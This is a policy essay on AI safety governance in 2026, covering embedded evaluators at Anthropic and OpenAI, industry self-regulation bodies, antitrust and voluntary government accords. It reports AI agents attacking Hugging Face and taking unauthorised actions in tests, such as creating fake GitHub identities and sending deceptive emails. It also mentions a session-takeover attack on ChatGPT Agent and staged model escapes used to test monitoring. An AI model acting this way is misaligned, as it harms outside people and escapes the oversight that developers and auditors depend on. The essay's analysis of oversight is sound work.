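Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants public accountability but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't choose them.

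### What OpenAI matched

OpenAI's version took nine weeks. During that time, in early October, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, the firings are likely to make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

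On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as in-house risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
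| Staff | Free to share as with a colleague, apart from a few subjects | Those OpenAI has approved | Those OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Own report, with no results on internal-only models |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read the parts that the public can't.

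Apollo's six evaluators will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo will need that right because it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

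The clearest comparison comes from METR, which works at both companies. At Anthropic, it has roughly the access of an internal risk team. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest of its kind, although METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment awaits agreement on its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

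The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This work is useful, but closer to consulting than to inspection.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

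As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were the main point of Amodei's proposal. This may be the largest gap. OpenAI tied the scheme to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's September promise. The accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, so the pilots plausibly satisfy it.

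Four months inside the company is still a large improvement on the access OpenAI gave before. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outside investigators got six days on site. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to five working days of testing and got four, though the evaluators' own standard suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. The four-month arrangement partly matches Amodei's pledge. It is more substantial than symbolic adoption but gives much less access than Altman promised.

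It is uncertain how much of the improvement Anthropic caused. Altman's promise came straight after Amodei's, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and had signed the accord. Within days of the promise, OpenAI backed a bill in Congress that would require outside evaluators at every frontier developer. Anthropic's clearest contribution was the phrase "employee-like access", which Altman had borrowed and reporters could compare with the November terms. Without it, OpenAI letting in four respected evaluators would have looked like an unqualified success.

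Altman's phrase was still too loose, because it let OpenAI decide which systems the evaluators would see, how long they would stay, and who would control publication. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked his colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's promise. A precise pledge would have settled most of those terms. The next company to go first should attach the contract to its announcement and ask rivals to sign the same one.

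### Google, Meta and xAI

Despite their leaders' statements in September, none of these three companies is known to have placed evaluators inside the company by early December. The White House accord gives them until 31 December to have an external auditor, so they aren't late under it, and it doesn't require the auditor to be embedded.

Google and Meta had allowed some outside scrutiny before any of this. Early in 2026 they, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review private evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the company. Each company could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. xAI did not participate.

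Google has also worked on a different solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published two weeks before Amodei's essay, describes tests of proprietary models inside a cryptographically secured environment. These tests suit a company that worries about leaks, because an evaluator can learn how a model behaves without taking a copy of it. But they can't show how the company trains its models or what its staff do after a bad result.

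Google is the most promising company to ask next. Hassabis is publicly in favour, and METR has worked there before. The request could simply be to give METR the same terms it has at Anthropic. If Google refused, the person asking could then find out which terms it objected to.

### Swapping tests

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a smaller exchange in which neither had to go first. Each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic's researchers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful.

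The swap required much less trust than embedding. Neither company gave the other access to its training, staff or unreleased models, and either could have stopped after one round. A competitor is also well qualified to find embarrassing faults. It has a reason to exaggerate them, but this matters less when the other company is about to publish its own findings.

Elon Musk proposed a larger version in September 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would be much harder to agree on because each company would learn what its competitors were about to launch. xAI could start modestly by repeating the 2025 exchange with one other company, using models already on sale.

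## Industry bodies and the rules of membership

A test swap between two companies lasts only as long as both stay interested. An industry body can last longer because it has its own staff, budget and rules, and because a company that leaves has something to lose.

### What members get

Economists call a benefit a club good if a group can share it and exclude outsiders, as a golf club does with its course. A self-regulatory body has to offer at least one club good to attract members. Safety alone won't attract them, because companies that never joined also benefit when members' models become less dangerous.

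Industry bodies usually attract members by offering a reputational benefit, a badge that customers, insurers and officials recognise. Members may also get a say in writing the standard and information, such as how someone got around another member's safeguards. As more companies join, the information becomes more useful but each member has less influence. Founders who care mostly about influence therefore have a reason to keep the body small.

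A membership badge alone isn't enough to make firms follow an industry body's rules. In the earlier example of six firms, each firm would lose a fixed 5 points by adopting a practice and gain 2.5, so none adopted. Suppose a body gives its members a benefit worth 4 points. A firm that joins and follows the rules comes out 1.5 points ahead, but a firm that joins and ignores them keeps all 4. If the body catches and expels rule-breakers with probability q, a rule-breaker can expect 4 × (1 − q) points, so a firm does better by following the rules only if q is above 0.625. With a benefit of 10 points, q only has to exceed 0.25.

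An industry body that improves its members' reputations but doesn't inspect them will probably recruit easily and change their behavior very little. It may even attract the companies with the worst safety practices, since they gain the most from looking respectable and save the most by ignoring the rules.

### Designing the rules

The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The same week in July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that how well such a body worked would depend on its design. FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, is the usual model for these plans and a useful comparison.

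US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. A voluntary body has to persuade companies to join, which gives reluctant companies bargaining power over the rules. The body can set stricter rules if it leaves those companies out, but then a serious competitor to its members is free to ignore the rules.

Executives from member companies understand the work, but if they fill the board, they have a reason to be lenient, because each knows that their own company may be the next to fail an inspection. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. Who picks the public members also matters, because companies given that choice can pick people who will go easy on them.

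It is easiest to check whether a company has a written policy. Checking whether staff follow it requires access to the company, and checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon requires skilled testers and a lot of computing power. Demis Hassabis wrote that funding for his proposed body would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", The Straits Times reported. A member that can cut its contribution after a bad report could pressure the testers, so it would be better to set each company's fee several years ahead.

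Expelling a member that fails to meet an industry body's rules ends the body's checks on the company that most needs them. Smaller penalties are easier to use, such as warning the company's directors, repeating an inspection at its expense, or publishing the failure. FINRA can also fine firms and bar people from the industry. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees it, had a chance to review the decision.

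### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The Canadian industry responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which the main US trade association adopted in 1988. Members had to follow six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. They reported on their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association is not known to have expelled any member for breaking the codes.

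Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used a government register of toxic emissions to compare more than 3,000 factories between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each factory's emissions by toxicity and estimated what a plant of its size and type would normally release. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable companies, and they improved more slowly than non-members once it was running.

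A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But the same researchers found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds, or about three per 100 plants a year.

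The two results may be compatible. An explosion destroys a company's factory and makes the news, so managers already want to prevent one, and even a programme without penalties can help them do it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI body without penalties might similarly reduce break-ins by stray agents, which embarrass the developer, but do little to improve the security of model weights, which benefits many people outside the company.

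### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another accident at any plant could shut down every plant.

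INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The inspectors, some of them borrowed from other companies, spend about two weeks watching people work and then grade the plant. At a closed annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut a plant down.

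Peer pressure didn't always work by itself. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the government ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and both the chairman and the president soon left. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the plant was closed and losing money.

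Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and a company loses money every day that a reactor stands idle. There is also no comparison group like King and Lenox's, because every company joined. The case for INPO therefore rests more on how it worked, which Rees documented in detail, than on the drop in shutdowns.

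INPO had inspections, which Responsible Care lacked, and an insurer and a regulator that could make a bad grade expensive. Its industry was also easier to work with because most electricity companies sold power in separate territories, so one could explain to another how it ran a reactor without losing customers to it.

AI developers compete for the same customers, and a good description of a safety method can reveal how a model works. They also haven't agreed on what a safe model looks like, whereas many nuclear managers had learned the same standards in the US Navy's reactor programme. US law requires reactor owners to carry insurance but doesn't require it of AI developers, and no federal agency licenses their models.

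The AI industry most resembles nuclear power in having few companies, which have reason to fear each other's accidents. The government has also shown that it can stop a release, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But it lifted the restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The nuclear regulator's powers helped INPO because companies knew roughly what would lead the regulator to use them. An AI company can't be sure that passing an industry test would protect it from the next export control, so the test is worth less to it. For now, an AI body would be closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

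### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership is open to companies that build frontier models and can show a commitment to safety.

The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as how to test for biological risks and how to write a frontier safety policy. With several philanthropies, it set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

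The Frontier Model Forum gives its members some of the benefits of a club but few of the obligations. It doesn't inspect or grade them, and it has no published penalty for members that break their own safety policies. This helps explain why Meta, which dislikes making safety decisions jointly, joined a group that includes OpenAI. The forum's information-sharing agreement is probably the most useful thing it has produced, but outsiders can't see how much the members share.

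李 reports that someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies solve much. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new institution.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. By the end of the month, the proposed body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

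The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Zuckerberg also reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李. The two chief executives may therefore have helped produce a body that their competitors control, an odd result for Zuckerberg, who has warned against leaving AI in a few hands.

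SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors

Clarifying earlier commitments may be the most valuable of these, because many of the commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

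The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models. Some in the group think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests. Industry money could pay for more testers and computers than CAISI has. But if SAFA both wrote the standard and ran the tests, its staff would have to admit a mistake in the standard whenever a dangerous model passed. It would be safer for SAFA to pay for extra tests and let CAISI or independent evaluators run them.

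Early plans left Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round, but the rules for joining were still undecided in September.

Names under discussion for senior posts at SAFA included Sriram Krishnan, the former Trump adviser who had ruled out an "FDA for AI"; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. 李 adds that nobody had yet approached some of these people. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but each would have to stay out of some decisions, because METR could need a certificate from SAFA for its own work and Christiano helps oversee one of the companies that SAFA would judge.

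As Stan noted, the early reports also didn't explain what SAFA could do to a member that breaks the rules. Enforcement is where SAFA differs most from FINRA. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and the SEC supervises it. They also cite the campaign group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, where he sees only a narrow role for self-regulators.

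| | What it checks | What happens to a member that fails | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | Members' own progress reports | Nothing, in practice | Nobody |
| INPO | Work inside each plant | A bad grade that peers see, higher premiums | Insurer and federal regulator |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing | No published penalty | Nobody |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Not announced | Nobody yet |

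Certifying auditors could give SAFA some of the power it lacks. The White House accord's six signatories need an external auditor, and an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. If officials accepted only auditors certified by SAFA, certification would matter even to companies that never joined, and those companies would have good reason to ask who wrote the auditors' test.

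SAFA seems to have still been a plan in early December 2026, with a launch hoped for by early 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had already launched, but none of the three companies is known to have confirmed this. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a self-regulator modelled on FINRA among the ideas people had suggested. They were writing mainly about legislation, so their list is only weak evidence that SAFA had not quietly launched, but a body meant to reassure the public would have little reason to start in secret.

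### What competition law allows

US competition law doesn't stop rivals from discussing safety. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of a particular attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains how far that reasoning might apply to AI. The table shows how it might apply to several agreements that members of a body like SAFA might want to make.

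| Possible agreement | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing model vulnerabilities, attack methods and defences | Low, if the information is technical |
| Using one form for incident reports | Low, if it leaves out prices, customers and business plans |
| Testing models jointly or setting testing standards | Moderate; depends on the effect on competition and outsiders |
| Telling each other release dates or planned spending on training | High |
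| Delaying training or releases together | Highest |

Officials from both parties have resisted an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

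Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the three companies didn't need one just to talk about safety. Both men could be right, because Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development, which might require a waiver.

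Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. But Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, said on 17 September that no company had contacted his office. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said any frontier lab that asked for a meeting would get one, and the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI.

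SAFA's founders should take him up on it. They could send the department their draft rules and ask for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it currently intends to challenge the rules. Most of the competition experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought letters or other guidance could help.

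One of those experts doubted that safety can justify a loss of competition, and cited a Supreme Court case from 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider this argument because competition law doesn't let an industry decide that competition is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making an argument close to the engineers'. A joint testing standard is easier to defend, since the companies can say that it makes their products better and can still compete to sell them.

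Government guidance wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. A suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Mondaq notes that courts may find an agency's guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

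Holland & Knight explain that existing law offers partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a standards organisation that notifies the authorities can avoid the triple damages that usually apply in competition cases. Such an organisation is expected to be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, and the protection doesn't cover the companies that take part. A body run by three companies for themselves might not qualify, so SAFA has a legal reason to let others in.

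### Smaller and open-source developers

The day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules, though he said he wasn't disputing the need for guardrails.

Companies have used safety standards to shut out competitors before. In 1980, a US fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, which would compete with steel tubing. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition law applied to the companies' actions. The scheme was harder to recognise because there were genuine questions about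 how plastic behaves in a fire.

Something similar could happen to open-weight models. If SAFA required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, OpenAI could comply by switching off access, but a company that had let the public download its model could not. The rule might be right for a model that can help make a pathogen, but applying it to one that writes mediocre phishing emails would mostly help companies that sell closed models.

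Cost can also exclude companies. If a round of tests costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a company with $50 million spends 10%.

The founders' main answer is that only the most capable models would face tests, a point Hassabis had already made in his essay. Lehane added that companies have often helped each other with safety, citing airlines as an example.

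Limiting the tests to frontier models deals fairly well with the cost, since a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to have it tested. But it doesn't deal with Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. An exempt company has no say in them, and if its next model reaches the frontier, the company must meet a standard its competitors wrote. The airline comparison doesn't help much either, because in the US a government agency writes the airlines' safety rules.

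SAFA could give smaller and open-weight developers votes on its standards now, before any of their models need testing. It could also publish its drafts, charge fees in proportion to revenue and let companies appeal to someone outside the industry. It should name the danger each proposed rule addresses and let companies prevent it in other ways. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some control, but they would find it easier to convince Ferguson that they weren't trying to keep competitors out.

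## Governments that ask rather than order

A government can influence AI developers in ways that no rival or industry body can. It can bring competing chief executives together to meet with a president. It employs weapons scientists who know secrets that companies can't legally obtain on their own. It can go easier on companies that cooperate and threaten all of them with a law. None of this requires a new statute, although lighter treatment and threats work better when a statute exists or companies believe one is coming.

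### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included having outside experts test models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The commitments applied only to models more capable than the best then available, so no company had to change a product it was already selling.

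The event gave the companies good publicity at a time when ChatGPT had made politicians nervous. The companies also knew that Biden was preparing an executive order. He issued it that October, using an existing defence law to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. A developer that had already promised to run such tests had less reason to object to the order.

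Nine more companies joined over the following year, and a few, including Google and Salesforce, published progress reports. But the commitments had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, only some of the sixteen companies explicitly said they would keep their promises, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. They may still have been testing models, since a company has little to gain from telling a new president that it supports his predecessor's programme. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop she expected federal pressure on the companies to ease. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office.

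### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain and South Korea tried next, at a summit in Seoul, and sought signatures from companies well beyond the United States. The first sixteen companies to sign included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

Each company promised to publish, before the following summit in France, how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. No other text discussed here contains a stricter promise. The companies could accept it because each would choose its own limit and write its own document.

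The hosts could not penalize companies, so they relied on publicity and a set date. The date seems to have mattered more, since five companies published their policies around the French summit of February 2025. But the summit's focus had changed by then. Olson's *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* describes a 799-word closing statement that was mostly about economic opportunity. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. About 60 countries signed the statement, but Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused because it thought the text was too vague on global governance.

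Olson argued that the summit should have turned the earlier promises into requirements to test models before release and share the results. It could at least have compared companies' newly published policies with their promises in Seoul. A year later the summit moved to New Delhi, where the final declaration had seven themes called "chakras". The French research and policy group CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

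### Testing in exchange for expertise

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests both companies' models by voluntary arrangement.

Developers that cooperate voluntarily get something useful in return. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists what only the federal government can provide, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, where Anthropic's staff can't easily judge whether an answer about bomb design reveals a secret they aren't allowed to know. The US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile therefore gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see.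 In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter based on this work that distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

Government testers also find more ordinary faults. In 2025 CAISI discovered a way to take over the computer session that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

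A developer that submits a model for testing risks having testers publish something embarrassing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in tests in July 2026, the British institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by AI models against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute bears some of the responsibility because it had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. It is now adding network controls, which another developer might reasonably ask to see before handing over a model.

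In the US, a broader testing scheme followed a period of heavy pressure on developers. On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI security, and in the same week two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft bill. OpenAI published its own proposal the day after the order (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Once a law looks likely, a company has a strong reason to write the first draft. Later that month the government imposed its export controls on two Anthropic models.

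On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies accepted a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that during that time the model would be kept in a high-security environment and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. This could considerably hinder a company that uses its newest model to help build the next one.

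The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. The June order allowed officials to classify the tests that decide which models it covers, and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Secrecy is sensible for a test question about nerve agents, but it is harder to defend for the definition of a covered model, because a small lab can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, and nobody outside can tell when a company has ignored them.

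Open-weight models appear to fall outside the scheme. Nolan says this could spare their developers some trouble or push customers towards closed models that look government-approved. If customers start to insist on that approval, the review will be voluntary only in theory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

### Lighter treatment under the EU Code

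Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act doesn't specify much of how developers should meet these requirements, so independent experts set out the details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, after taking comments from about a thousand participants.

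A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also promised that, for the first year, it wouldn't treat a signatory acting in good faith as having broken its commitments if it didn't carry them all out immediately. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

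The Code's safety chapter is much more specific than any of the summit texts. A developer has to write a risk framework, send the Commission a report on each covered model, and use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It has two days to report if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

More than two dozen companies signed at the start, but many were too small for the safety chapter to apply to them. Google is a more interesting case because it signed even though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the Act and the Code risked slowing down AI in Europe. Google probably valued predictable treatment more than the satisfaction of refusing.

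That didn't persuade Meta to sign, so it gave up the easier way of proving compliance but still has the same legal duties. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the most demanding of the three for a frontier developer, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

The Commission's year of leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act, including with fines. CeSIA compares the Act with European aviation rules in *Attachez vos ceintures* ("fasten your seat belts"). The aviation agency checks the manufacturer's evidence, and its own pilots take part in test flights before an aircraft enters service. Under the Code, the developer arranges most of the testing and submits a report.

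### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, several lab leaders were calling for a slower pace. Trump wanted neither a slowdown nor a new law. On 29 September he hosted Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where he and their executives signed a page of commitments. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which has four points:

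1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
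4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet. Under the first point, the company should have an alarm for this. The internal team should have staged an escape beforehand to see whether the alarm goes off, and the auditor should have checked that the staged escape was realistic. If the auditor thought the staged escape was too easy to detect and the engineers did nothing in response, the board committee should ask why.

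This is a reasonable design that banks and public companies have long used. But all four layers are either part of the company or under contract with it. The four points don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

The accord also has no penalties. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises compliance and that the government doesn't certify anything. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that, when asked about misuse of the models, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it, and didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is unfortunate because the FTC is the agency that can act when a company deceives its customers, for example by advertising a safety check it never carried out.

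Each signatory had a reason to like the text. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Mark Zuckerberg had been arguing for two weeks. Jensen Huang got an agreement with no slowdown in it. Dario Amodei got outside evaluation, though he said afterwards that ways to deal with AI's risks were "still under discussion". All six could also appear with the president while the public was worried about their products.

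The threat of regulation was weaker. The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A company that signed only to head off a federal law may not have needed to. The signatories were probably more worried about the government's power to stop particular releases, which it had used on Anthropic in June.

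The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the signatories and members of the administration's AI task force met and set dates, which CNA reported. SpaceX attended for xAI.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
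| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (companies only "will aim to" do this) |

A company has to hire its auditor within four weeks, but the minimum standards the auditor would naturally check don't have to exist until a month later. With nothing to check, the auditor may end up helping to write the standards and then judging its own work.

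The accord wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't establish who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists several months and access to internal records, while the other pays a firm that helped design its controls to check a small part of them. A customer who hears that both passed an independent audit can't tell which assessment was more rigorous.

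Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so the stricter rules she proposes would be good for her business. But she is right about the gap, because the four points don't distinguish Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, from Transluce, which assesses OpenAI without payment.

Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and an outside check on the quality of assessors' work. Reaching agreement could take most of a year. In the meantime, the White House could ask each company to name its auditor and disclose what other business the two do together, what the auditor may not see, and who can stop the auditor from publishing. None of these disclosures would require a new standard, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

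### The Paris Call of November 2026

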